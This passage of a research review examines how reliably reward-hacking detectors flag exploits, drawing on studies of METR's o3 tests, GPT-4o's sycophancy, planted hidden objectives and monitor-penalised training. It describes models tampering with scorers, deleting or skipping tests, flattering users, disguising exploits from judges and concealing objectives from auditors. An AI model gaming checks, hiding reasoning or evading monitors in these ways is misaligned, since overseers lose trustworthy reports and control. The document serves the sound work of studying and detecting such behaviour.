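The labels are less certain than those in *EvilGenie*, and many of the items are writing tasks rather than code. A mechanical check labeled only 334 items. It looks for the line of the test program that verifies the agent's answer and counts removing that line as an exploit. People checked the labels of 936 items, and an AI judge checked those of another 2,146. The remaining 1,605 items come from a dataset with unverified labels.

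The 936 human-checked items are multi-turn transcripts of agents using tools. They come from MALT, a METR dataset, and from TRACE, a benchmark that Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) introduced in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. The four strongest models with results on all six datasets were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these transcripts than on the other items.

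Missed exploits account for most of that gap. Recall fell by 25 to 28 points for all four models. The published differences imply that the false positive rate rose from about 2% to 10% for Qwen 3.5 Flash and fell slightly for the other three. GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged about 42% of clean items in the other datasets but 7% of clean tool-use transcripts. A false positive rate measured on one kind of text can therefore be several times too high or too low for another. The datasets differ in length, task, format and labelling method, so the comparison doesn't show which of these matters.

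TRACE is a useful test because its clean examples are deliberately difficult. Deshpande and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write coding transcripts, which three software engineers reviewed. After review, 517 transcripts remained, of which 249 are benign. Each benign transcript's prompt started from a particular exploit and asked for a case that looks suspicious until the reader thinks it through. These transcripts come closer to testing a flag on good but unusual answers than a random sample of clean code would.

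Despite these difficult examples, the detectors again erred mainly by missing exploits. The benchmark's detection rate is the average of two F1 scores, one for exploits and one for benign transcripts. When models judged one transcript at a time, GPT-5.2 had the best rate, 45%, while a detector that never flagged anything would score about 33%. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged no benign transcripts but had very low recall. The best rate rose to 63% when models judged transcripts in groups and could compare them. Models also identified the type of exploit better when more of the group was benign, which is encouraging for early training, when most outputs are clean.

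In a check of agreement between detectors, all the detectors flagged the same 3.5% of the benign transcripts. If the labels are right, each detector had a false positive rate of at least 3.5%. A unanimous flag may also indicate a wrong label, since the engineers did not always agree on whether a transcript contained an exploit (Cohen's kappa was 0.78).

### The choice of negative examples

The non-exploits (negatives) in a test set can change the false positive rate as much as the detector does. For example, *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) uses Terminal-Wrench, a dataset of agents working on command-line tasks. The paper's test set contains 223 exploits and two kinds of negatives. In 219 ordinary runs, the agent solved the task without any mention of hacking. In 248 others, the prompt told the agent to hack, but the agent either solved the task legitimately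 or earned no reward.

GPT-5.4 then gave each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The median was 0.05 for ordinary runs and 0.94 for runs where the agent was told to hack but failed to do so. Belenky and colleagues excluded the second group when they evaluated GPT-5.4 because they thought it was right for the model to react to signs of an adversarial assignment.

Suppose a threshold of 0.9 flags 5% of the ordinary runs. It would also flag at least half of the told-to-hack runs, since their median is above 0.9. With GPT-5.4 and its threshold unchanged, the false positive rate would be 5% if only the ordinary runs count as negatives, at least 29% if both groups do, and at least 50% if only the told-to-hack runs do.

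The choice of negatives also affects their own detector, a small network trained on labelled runs. At a 5% false positive rate, its recall was 83% with both groups of negatives and 91% with only the ordinary runs. Its AUC rose from 0.947 to 0.965, which implies an AUC of about 0.93 against the told-to-hack runs alone.

Ordinary runs make realistic negatives because they are more like the clean outputs a developer would see when nobody has told the model to hack. However, every exploit in this test set came from an agent that was told to hack. If all the negatives are ordinary runs, a detector that only recognises traces of those instructions will score well. Told-to-hack negatives test whether a detector recognises the exploit itself. The dataset's makers had rewritten the transcripts to remove traces of the instructions, but Belenky and colleagues still found references to the assignment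 in 34% of the exploits and discarded those exploits.

It is also unclear whether all the told-to-hack runs are non-exploits. About half of them earned no reward, and Belenky and colleagues treat these as refusals in which the agent also failed the task. *RH-Detect*, which added Terminal-Wrench after its experiments, describes such runs as unsuccessful attacks and excludes them as ambiguous. If some of the agents tried to hack and failed, GPT-5.4's suspicion of those runs was justified.

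A detector could also learn the shortcut of flagging every answer to tasks that are easier to exploit. Two of the datasets in *RH-Detect* avoid this by including a clean answer to the same prompt for most or all of their exploits. For MALT, the researchers chose clean runs by the same model on the same task where they could, and otherwise used runs on a related task or any reviewed run.

### Whether the flag or the label was wrong

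*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two separate labels for cheating on coding tasks. One records whether the agent attempted a shortcut. The other also requires the shortcut to succeed, meaning the code passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. An agent that deletes a failing test has tried to cheat, even if another test still fails and it gets no reward. A flag on a failed attempt like this is correct under the first label and a false positive under the second.

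The dataset contains 173,561 runs by Qwen3-8B on programming-contest problems. The prompts encouraged shortcuts, because under a neutral prompt only 0.9% of runs contained one. At first, an AI judge labelled only the runs that passed the visible tests or changed the test file, and the rest counted as clean. An audit then found many failed attempts among the runs counted as clean. Labelling these added 8,413 positives, for a total of 34,273. Under the original labels, about 25% of the flags from a perfect detector of attempts would have counted as false positives.

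The corrected labels agreed with an LLM-assisted human audit on 97.0% of 305 runs. Jiang and colleagues argue that detectors should learn to recognise attempted exploits, because training should discourage failed attempts too. This seems right, and flagging attempts loses few real improvements, since a failed shortcut is rarely a better answer. The exceptions are 150 runs that the attempt label counts as exploits because they special-cased the visible inputs, even though they also solved the hidden tests.

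Similar disputes arise over reasoning that never reaches the final answer. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* tests a detector that reads a coding model's activations and was trained on synthetic text. The detector flagged all 278 exploits among 553 responses and 14 of the other 275, a false positive rate of about 5%. Several of these 14 apparent false positives involve such reasoning, which the labels didn't cover because they came from fixed rules that searched only the final answer for three patterns of exploit code.

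The AI judge's finding of exploit-related reasoning in ten of the 14 doesn't mean that ten labels were wrong, because the judge marked passages that merely considered an exploit as well as passages that committed to one. The paper describes all 14 cases, and they divide roughly as follows:

- In six, the model discussed an exploit and then rejected or abandoned it. These look like mistakes by the detector.
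- In two, the final answer contained suspicious code that the rules did not count. One had a patch to the test reports, and the other had a command that ends the program with a success code. These labels are doubtful.
- In one, the model committed to an exploit but stopped before writing a final answer, so the rules had no code to search.
- In three, the model settled for a placeholder, such as always returning the same value, after calling the idea a hack. These are not honest solutions, but they don't use any of the three known exploits either.
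- In two, the reasoning proposed an exploit that the rules did not find in the final answer.

The six flagged responses that considered an exploit and rejected it matter most for training. A developer wants the model to reject exploits, but penalising these responses could teach it to stop mentioning exploits instead. The researchers had anticipated this problem, and about a quarter of the synthetic training texts show a model considering an exploit and then solving the task honestly. The detector still flagged these six responses.

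The count of 14 also depends on which responses the researchers included. Before splitting the data into training and test sets, they removed 24 responses that had no final answer but whose reasoning, according to the judge, committed to an exploit. The rules would have labelled these as honest, so keeping them would probably have added several apparent false positives.

### What wrong flags cost during training

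Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, measured more directly how much harm wrong flags do in training, which error rates on a fixed test set don't show. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Correct code earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5. A loophole in the environment let the model redefine the function that tests its code. The model learned to exploit this loophole in all ten runs without a detector, although nothing in the prompt or earlier training encouraged it to.

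Wong and colleagues tested two realistic detectors, an activation probe trained on labelled examples from other tasks and a prompted judge, Qwen3 235B. Before training, they set each detector's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate, and each flag led to a penalty. For comparison, they simulated weaker detectors by randomly flipping correct labels until 90%, 70% or 50% were accurate.

Most runs with the realistic detectors still ended in hacking. The researchers also measured the share of problems the trained model could solve with the loophole closed. With the judge, this share was slightly above the untrained model's but far below that of a model trained without the loophole. With the probe, it was slightly below the untrained model's. The simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat the realistic ones on both hacking and problem-solving, even though the realistic ones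 were at least as accurate before training.

A simple calculation shows how false positives affect the policy's incentives. Let $s$ be the share of problems that it can solve honestly, $R$ the detector's recall and $F$ its false positive rate, and let the penalty cancel the 3 points for a correct answer. The expected rewards are

$$\text{honest attempt: } 0.5 + 3s - 3F, \qquad \text{exploit: } 0.5 + 3 - 3R.$$

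Honest attempts earn more on average than exploits when $R - F > 1 - s$. In Wong and colleagues' example, the policy solves 35% of problems and the detector is 90% accurate, so an honest attempt earns an average of 1.25 points and an exploit earns 0.8. At 70% accuracy, an honest attempt would earn 0.65 and an exploit 1.4. Raising the false positive rate by one percentage point favours exploits as much as lowering recall by one point.

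The calculation also suggests that easier problems reduce hacking because a higher $s$ makes honest work more rewarding. On an easier set of problems, only 60% of the runs without a detector ended in hacking, and hacking was also less frequent in the runs with detectors.

The realistic detectors did worse than their accuracy suggested because their errors followed patterns that the policy could learn. For example, 29% of the exploits the policy wrote under the judge included an explanation after the code, compared with 5% without a judge. These explanations made the judge slightly less likely to recognise an exploit. Three other judges not used in training were also 30% to 34% less accurate on these outputs. These judges would have been poor sources of reference labels, whereas the hidden tests were unaffected.

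Judges' accuracy before training poorly predicted which judge would produce the best policy. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B scored about the same on the validation set, but the policy trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of problems, while the one trained with Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%.

Wong and colleagues recommend accepting more false positives in exchange for higher recall. In their experiments, the policy still learned the exploit when penalties were rare or small. More frequent or larger penalties suppressed it better. But when the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the weight of the reward for correct code, the policy ended up writing only wrong answers in 40% of runs. It did so because wrong answers helped it get a low score from the probe.

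Dropping flagged outputs instead of penalising them helped with the probe but not with the judge. The policy no longer learned to disguise its activations from the probe, though it could still exploit mistakes the probe already made.

A test outside coding suggests that extra false positives can have little effect on performance. In a medical chat environment, the exploit was to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Wong and colleagues lowered the detectors' thresholds, used easier questions, and either dropped the probe's flagged outputs or switched to a stronger judge. Compared with training without a detector, exploits fell by about 22 percentage points with the probe and 23 with the judge. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and not at all with the judge. Since they made several changes at once, the result doesn't isolate how much the extra false positives reduced performance,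 but the reduction can't have been large unless the other changes offset it.

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* also used the activation detector with 14 false positives as a training penalty. The penalty kept hacking near zero in three runs, and the trained models solved more held-out problems without exploits than models trained without the penalty. A linear probe that was worse at detecting exploits was about equally effective as a penalty.

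These performance figures don't show which honest answers the detectors penalised. A policy can lose skill because false positives penalise good code, or because it learns to exploit the loophole and stops learning to solve the tasks properly. The simulated detectors only partly separate these causes. Their errors are random, so the policy can't learn to evade them, and its performance still improved as their accuracy rose. But false positives from real flags probably fall mainly on unusual good answers, and simulations with random errors can't show the effect of that.

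## Whether the validation setups resemble production training

Nearly every error rate given so far comes from a model much smaller than the ones companies release, trained on one kind of task with one source of reward. Production training combines many tasks and rewards, and developers publish little about the exploits it produces. The best public accounts describe models that flatter users and coding agents that tamper with their tests. Neither behaviour clearly meets the three criteria (redundancy, over-caution and deviation) that Miao and colleagues gave GPT-4 for labelling exploits.

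### The sycophancy episode at OpenAI

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several weighted reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

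No exploit detector caught the model's sycophancy before launch. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway on a Thursday, and by Sunday early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear.

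OpenAI's case differs from the usual simulation, in which a policy exploits the errors of a single proxy. Each of OpenAI's changes had looked beneficial when tested individually, and the problem seems to have come from combining them. A flag based on disagreement between reward models might well have failed to trigger, since models trained on the same users' ratings would share the bias.

The A/B test had a similar weakness. OpenAI's metrics for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the new reward signal used. A bias in those ratings would raise both the training reward and the test result. The gold-model simulations have this problem when the proxy and the gold model share an error, but here the shared error came from people.

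### When people prefer the exploit

Most of the standards in the earlier sections are meant to approximate human preference. The GPT-4o episode suggests that human preference can be the wrong standard. If users prefer a sycophantic answer to the baseline output, the baseline rule counts the answer as an improvement and a flag on it as a false positive. But the flag is correct under the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

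Suppose a flag marks 100 answers, of which 70 are sycophantic and 30 are real improvements. Users prefer 60% of the sycophantic answers and 90% of the improvements to the baseline outputs. Judged by user preference, 42 + 27 = 69 of the flags are wrong, compared with 30 by the developer's standard. Even a perfect flag, which marked only sycophantic answers, would appear to be wrong 60% of the time by user preference.

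Collecting more user preferences would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. A developer could recover the true 30% with the Rogan–Gladen correction, using $q_0 = 0.4$ and $q_1 = 0.9$ in this example, but this would more than triple the margin of error. Reviewers would also have to label a sample by the developer's standard, and with enough of those labels the developer wouldn't need user preferences.

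OpenAI doesn't report how often users preferred individual sycophantic answers, so the size of this effect is unknown. User feedback also contributed to the decision to withdraw the update, which suggests that people's judgement can depend on when and how a developer asks. A user may enjoy one flattering answer but get tired of flattery after several more. Comparisons of single answers, which nearly all the validation studies use, can't detect a harm that builds up over many conversations.

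### How METR found exploits in o3

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes exploits by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. METR tested o3 on two suites of software and AI research tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its code searched the scoring program for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled a step that the timing measurement depended on, so it seemed to run almost instantly. In another task, o3 redefined the equality test so that any answer would match the correct one. In a third, it replaced the evaluator with one that always gave a perfect score.

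Nobody had planted these exploits or asked for them. When METR added instructions to one task telling o3 to solve it as intended or not to cheat, o3 still planned to exploit the scoring in most runs. It also did so in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists whose research had real-world consequences.

Even so, this is indirect evidence about training because, as METR points out, o3 received no reward for its scores on these tasks. Its behaviour suggests that it had learned to exploit scoring during training, in environments that were probably similar.

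METR found exploits in 0.7% of HCAST runs. They were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of at least 30%, and every run of one RE-Bench task contained one. This is possibly because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. With the earlier example flag, which has a recall of 79% and a false positive rate of 6%, about 92% of flagged runs would contain no exploit at the HCAST rate, compared with 15% at a rate of 30%. The prevalence of exploits can therefore vary as much between tasks for one finished model as it does over a whole training run.

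To find the exploits, METR examined unusually high scores on RE-Bench. Most HCAST tasks have only two possible scores, so METR used a monitor there, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short prompt. METR says both methods have a "very high false-positive rate" but gives no figure. It used them only to select runs for people to review. Selecting high scores is much like using the proxy reward as a flag and has the same weakness.

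METR compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both found the same two exploits. The monitor found two more that the score method missed, and the score method found one that the monitor missed. If the methods miss exploits independently, their overlap gives an estimate of the total number of exploits. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping:

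$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{4 \times 3}{2} = 6$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of exploits that each method found, and $m$ is the number that both found. The two methods found five different exploits between them, so about one more probably escaped both. The monitor caught two of the score method's three exploits, a recall of 67%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 21% to 94%. The true total would be higher than this estimate if both methods tend to miss the same exploits, such as subtle ones that raise the score only a little.

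Reviewers could not always agree on what counted as an exploit. On one task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers to some programming problems as if they were stored nearby, but no such answers existed. METR counted this as reward hacking because o3 might have learned the habit in training. If a study counted only successful exploits, a flag on these runs would be a false positive, much like a flag on a failed shortcut under HACKTRACE's stricter label.

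METR also tested a prompted classifier that reads a model's reasoning. OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3, then gave METR the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random cases from the rest. METR's reviewers confirmed that the classifier had correctly identified reasoning about reward hacking. This is a good result, but those 15 cases are the top 0.5%, where a classifier should be most precise. The random cases are too few to measure missed exploits. Even if all 10 contained no exploits, the upper 95% limit on the exploit rate among the remaining queries would be about 28%.

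METR (2025) had begun using language-model monitors like these on its evaluations but had no trusted labels to check them against, so it built MALT, the set of manually reviewed transcripts that RH-Detect later drew on. MALT includes exploits that arose naturally, exploits that METR prompted, and confirmed clean runs. The natural exploits are more realistic than planted ones, but they can enter a dataset only after someone finds them, so recall measured on them will probably be higher than recall on all exploits.

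### Exploits during developers' own training

OpenAI's 2025 paper on monitoring reasoning models shows production training more directly. A model training on coding tasks learned to end the test program early with a success code and to cause tests to be skipped. A GPT-4o monitor caught 95% of these exploits when it could read the model's reasoning and 60% when it saw only the model's actions. These are recall figures, so they don't show how many honest solutions the monitor flagged.

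The same paper found that penalising a model for reasoning about exploits could teach it to hide the reasoning and continue exploiting. METR cites this result in its warning against using a monitor's verdict as a penalty, and suggests that developers use the monitor to find and repair weaknesses in the scoring function. This would also make false positives less harmful, because a wrong flag would waste some of an engineer's time but the policy would still learn from the good answer.

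For its November 2025 paper on reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about possible exploits, through synthetic documents or a prompt. It then trained the model in coding environments from its own production training, choosing ones it knew to be exploitable. The model learned the exploits and also began to behave badly in unrelated tests. The tasks and rewards were realistic, but the rate of exploits was not, because the researchers had already told the model about possible exploits.

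### How the setups compare

The table compares several validation setups with the GPT-4o update and METR's tests of o3. It includes one study of planted exploits, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues.

| Setting | Model | Source of reward | Exploits | Origin | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-model simulations | 1.2B to 6B | Learned reward model | Any fall in gold score | Arose in training, often after label flips | Not counted |
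| Miao and colleagues | 7B to 8B | Learned reward model | Repetition, refusal, irrelevance | Arose in training | Shown in plots |
| Akter and colleagues | 8B and 70B | AI judge | Mostly formatting | Arose in training | 17% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 8B | Coding tests | Special-casing, changed tests | Prompted | 20% |
| Marks and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Simulated biased reward model | 52 invented biases | Planted | Varies by bias |
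| GPT-4o update | Large commercial model | Several signals, including user ratings | Flattery, validation | Arose unaided | Not published |
| o3 in METR's tests | Large commercial model | Training reward not published | Tampering with scoring | Arose unaided | 0.7% on HCAST, at least 30% on RE-Bench |

Reference labels are less reliable for a strong policy than for a weak one. A weak policy that exploits its proxy often produces text that is obviously bad, such as a reply that repeats itself. A strong policy can produce wrong answers that look right, as well as good answers that a reviewer doesn't expect. METR writes that recognising an exploit can take specific knowledge of the field, even when a program computes the score, because a clever optimisation and a fragile trick may look alike. It expects exploits to become harder to recognise as models improve.

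The source of the reward determines which flags a developer can use. Ensemble disagreement and InfoRM's outliers need a learned reward model. The exploits in o3's runs targeted scoring programs, which have neither an ensemble nor a latent space. A developer could still fit a separate reward model and look for outliers, but none of the studies tests this. Energy loss could be measured on coding tasks, but Miao and colleagues validated it on dialogue and summaries.

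The type of exploit also matters, since the Evaluator Stress Test and Beigi and colleagues' Auditor both did poorly on some types they were not designed or trained to detect. GPT-4o's sycophancy is closest to the Auditor's sycophancy task, but the exploit in that task is agreeing with a mistaken user. Validating a user's anger, as GPT-4o did, involves no factual error, so a reviewer has nothing definite to check it against.

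Exploit prevalence in the validation sets is mostly between 17% and 51%, far above the 0.7% that METR found on HCAST. The 0.7% isn't a general estimate for production training either, because it comes from a finished model and leaves out any exploits that METR missed. The developers' accounts described here don't follow prevalence through a whole training run. Since no single prevalence is clearly realistic, a study could calculate the share of flags that are wrong at a range of prevalences, perhaps from 0.1% to 50%.

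### Planted exploits

Researchers who plant an exploit know what to look for, so they can get labels with little effort, and the labels appear exact. Marks and colleagues invented 52 reward model biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, favouring Python variable names in a style that Python programmers avoid, and penalising advice to see a doctor. They trained a model on synthetic documents that described all 52 biases as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, using demonstrations and reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model. The model also exploited the other five.

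To measure this, they used a language model to decide whether each bias was applicable to a response and whether the response applied it:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{responses in which the bias is applied}}{\text{responses in which it is applicable}}$$

The measure of chocolate bias is the share of recipe responses in which the recipe includes chocolate. This share should stay about the same if training has no effect, so it works well for detecting a change in the model's behaviour, but the rule behind it works less well for labelling individual outputs. A good brownie recipe contains chocolate, so the rule would count it as an exploit. A study that used these labels would then treat an exploit flag on that recipe as correct, although the recipe exploits nothing.

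Suppose a flag marks 100 recipes with chocolate, and the chocolate belongs in 40 of them. The labels would give a false discovery proportion of 0%, but the true figure is 40%. A better label would record whether the answer would be at least as good without the feature. That requires judging quality, so planting the exploit doesn't remove the need for gold preferences.

Marks and colleagues also ran an auditing game in which four teams looked for the model's hidden objective. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded. The researchers warn that the search may have been unrealistically easy, because a small part of the training data stated the fictional biases explicitly. In production, an exploit usually comes from a reward that nobody meant to give, so the training data may contain no description of it.

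Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B. They argue that the threat is realistic because leading models are known to exploit reward models' biases, which contributes to sycophancy. This is a fair argument about the kind of failure, but their reward was further from production. They scored each answer by how many biases it applied, then used DPO to train the model to prefer high-scoring answers. A real proxy mostly rewards quality, so optimising it produces improvements as well as exploits, whereas rewarding only biases produces few improvements for a flag to mark by mistake.

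Sheshadri and colleagues also found a possible basis for a flag. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activations into many features, and found one feature that became active where the model applied a bias. It responded to several biases, including unnecessary decimal places and unrequested film recommendations. But in the original Llama model, it was active mainly on scientific and technical text, such as chemistry terms, so a flag based on it could mark many ordinary technical answers. They don't report a false positive rate for such a flag.

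### Do results from small setups carry over?

The best argument that the validation setups resemble production training is that the same exploits appear at very different scales. In the LeetCode environment, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to redefine the function that tested its code, much as o3 replaced METR's evaluator. Both exploits probably have the same cause, an error in the scoring that training rewards. Small experiments also let researchers repeat a run ten times and change one factor at a time, which would be very expensive with a frontier model. Some planted behaviour has carried over between models too, as both the Claude model and the Llama model went on to exploit biases that the researchers had left out of training.

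The evidence is weaker for detectors than for exploits. Marks and colleagues tried two ways of getting their model to reveal its training by writing text outside its usual role as an assistant. The model mentioned the reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples with one method and 11.4% with the other. When Sheshadri and colleagues tried the same methods on their replication, both rates fell to nearly zero after the model learned to conceal its objective. The two models had the same list of biases and learned from the same synthetic documents. If a detection method can work in one setup and fail in another so similar, its error rates are unlikely to hold in production.

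RH-Detect also suggests this, since its detectors missed many more exploits on tool-use transcripts than on the other items. Early exploits may also differ from later ones. Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on examples of exploits in coding problems. They then searched its reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". When about 0.45% of the model's attempts were exploits, the reasoning for 35 of 56 exploits contained no such word. When 6.6% of attempts were exploits, this was true of only 32 of 192. In many of the early exploits, ordinary reasoning seemed to have accidentally produced code that the checker wrongly accepted.

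A flag based on these words would have had a recall of 38% at the earlier point and 83% at the later one. If it also marked 1% of honest attempts throughout, 86% of its flags would be wrong at the earlier point and 15% at the later one. If recall were 83% throughout, 73% of its flags would be wrong at the earlier point. The usual calculation changes only prevalence, so it can underestimate the share of wrong flags at the start of training.

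EleutherAI's main experiment shows how a small setup can make detection look too easy. The researchers estimated how likely the model was to exploit each type of problem, and used the trend over early checkpoints to predict which exploits would become common. The best method had an AUC of 1.00, but most of the test was distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on ordinary data. The researchers say this is much easier than predicting exploits within a single reinforcement-learning run, and the method still needs testing in such runs. They also placed hints about the exploits in the problems and trained on examples instead of using reinforcement learning.

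Small setups seem reliable for showing that a type of failure can happen and explaining why. They can also rule out a flag that fails even under easy conditions. They are poor guides to the error rates a developer should expect, because those depend on the exploits and good answers in a particular training run and on how common the exploits are. The ranking of two flags may carry over better than their error rates, but only if the small setup contained the types of exploit that occur in production.

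### Making audits more realistic

Developers also test finished models in simulated tasks, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) studied whether more realistic simulations change how often a model exploits its tests. They used Petri, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays it out with the model being tested. The auditor normally has to invent everything, including the codebase and the tools, but Kissane and colleagues gave it real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt.

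They measured realism by showing a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the audit for the real transcript. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, the rate would be 50%.

The main experiment had five scenarios with ten audits each. In every scenario, the model had to fix a bug but faced a test it could not pass, and it was explicitly told not to change the tests. The real resources raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. Sonnet 4.5's rate of exploiting the tests did not change significantly. The rate for Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for frequent reward hacking, rose slightly, but with wide error bars.

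This is mildly reassuring for validation studies that use artificial coding tasks, since a large gain in realism made no clear difference to behaviour. But the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. If about half of the audits in each condition contained an exploit, the margin of error for comparing 50 audits with 50 others would be about 20 percentage points. At an exploit rate of 10%, it would be about 12 points.

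Another instance of Sonnet 4.5 judged which transcripts contained an exploit, and its mistakes would shrink any measured difference. If it were as accurate as the earlier example flag, a true increase of 20 points would be measured as about 15. If realistic codebases also make exploits harder for the judge to recognise, the measurement could miss a real increase entirely.

The audits were still easy to recognise, since the judge identified them correctly in about two-thirds of pairs. Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is or isn't being tested. They also compared the audits with only 25 to 30 real transcripts at a time. One of the two comparison sets came entirely from Kissane's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

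Realistic surroundings helped less when the situation was suspicious. In a scenario where the model learned that it would soon be shut down, the resources alone left the win rate near zero against a varied set of real transcripts. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the resources as well raised it to 19.3%. The judge produced false positives too, mistaking some real conversations for tests, especially harmful or strange ones.

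The study doesn't establish whether flags make more mistakes in realistic settings. Researchers could test this by running the same flag on both the basic and the more realistic audits and having people label a sample from each. The study also concerns models that have finished training. Whether a policy learns an exploit during training depends on which outputs earn a reward, and making a simulated codebase look more authentic doesn't necessarily change which outputs do.

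### What outsiders can learn about production monitoring

Developers are best placed to measure false positives in production because they have the training outputs and can label them. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how Anthropic evaluated its automated monitors and how it monitors models during training, evaluation and internal use. These monitors cover a wider range of misconduct than reward exploits, but measuring their false positives raises the same problems.

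*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's conclusion that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

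The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. They had no independent access to the monitors or to a sample of transcripts, so they could not calculate error rates themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing from it. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

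METR (2026) raised a related concern in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was over the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which corresponds to the recall of an exploit flag. If a model can tell that it is being tested, an assessment that finds little misconduct may have missed some.

Greater access has helped reviewers more than the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal evidence, though on the separate question of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. The false positive rate of an exploit flag should be easier to disclose. A developer could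 publish the number of outputs it flagged, the size of the human-labelled sample and the number of errors in that sample without revealing its prompts, code or training method.
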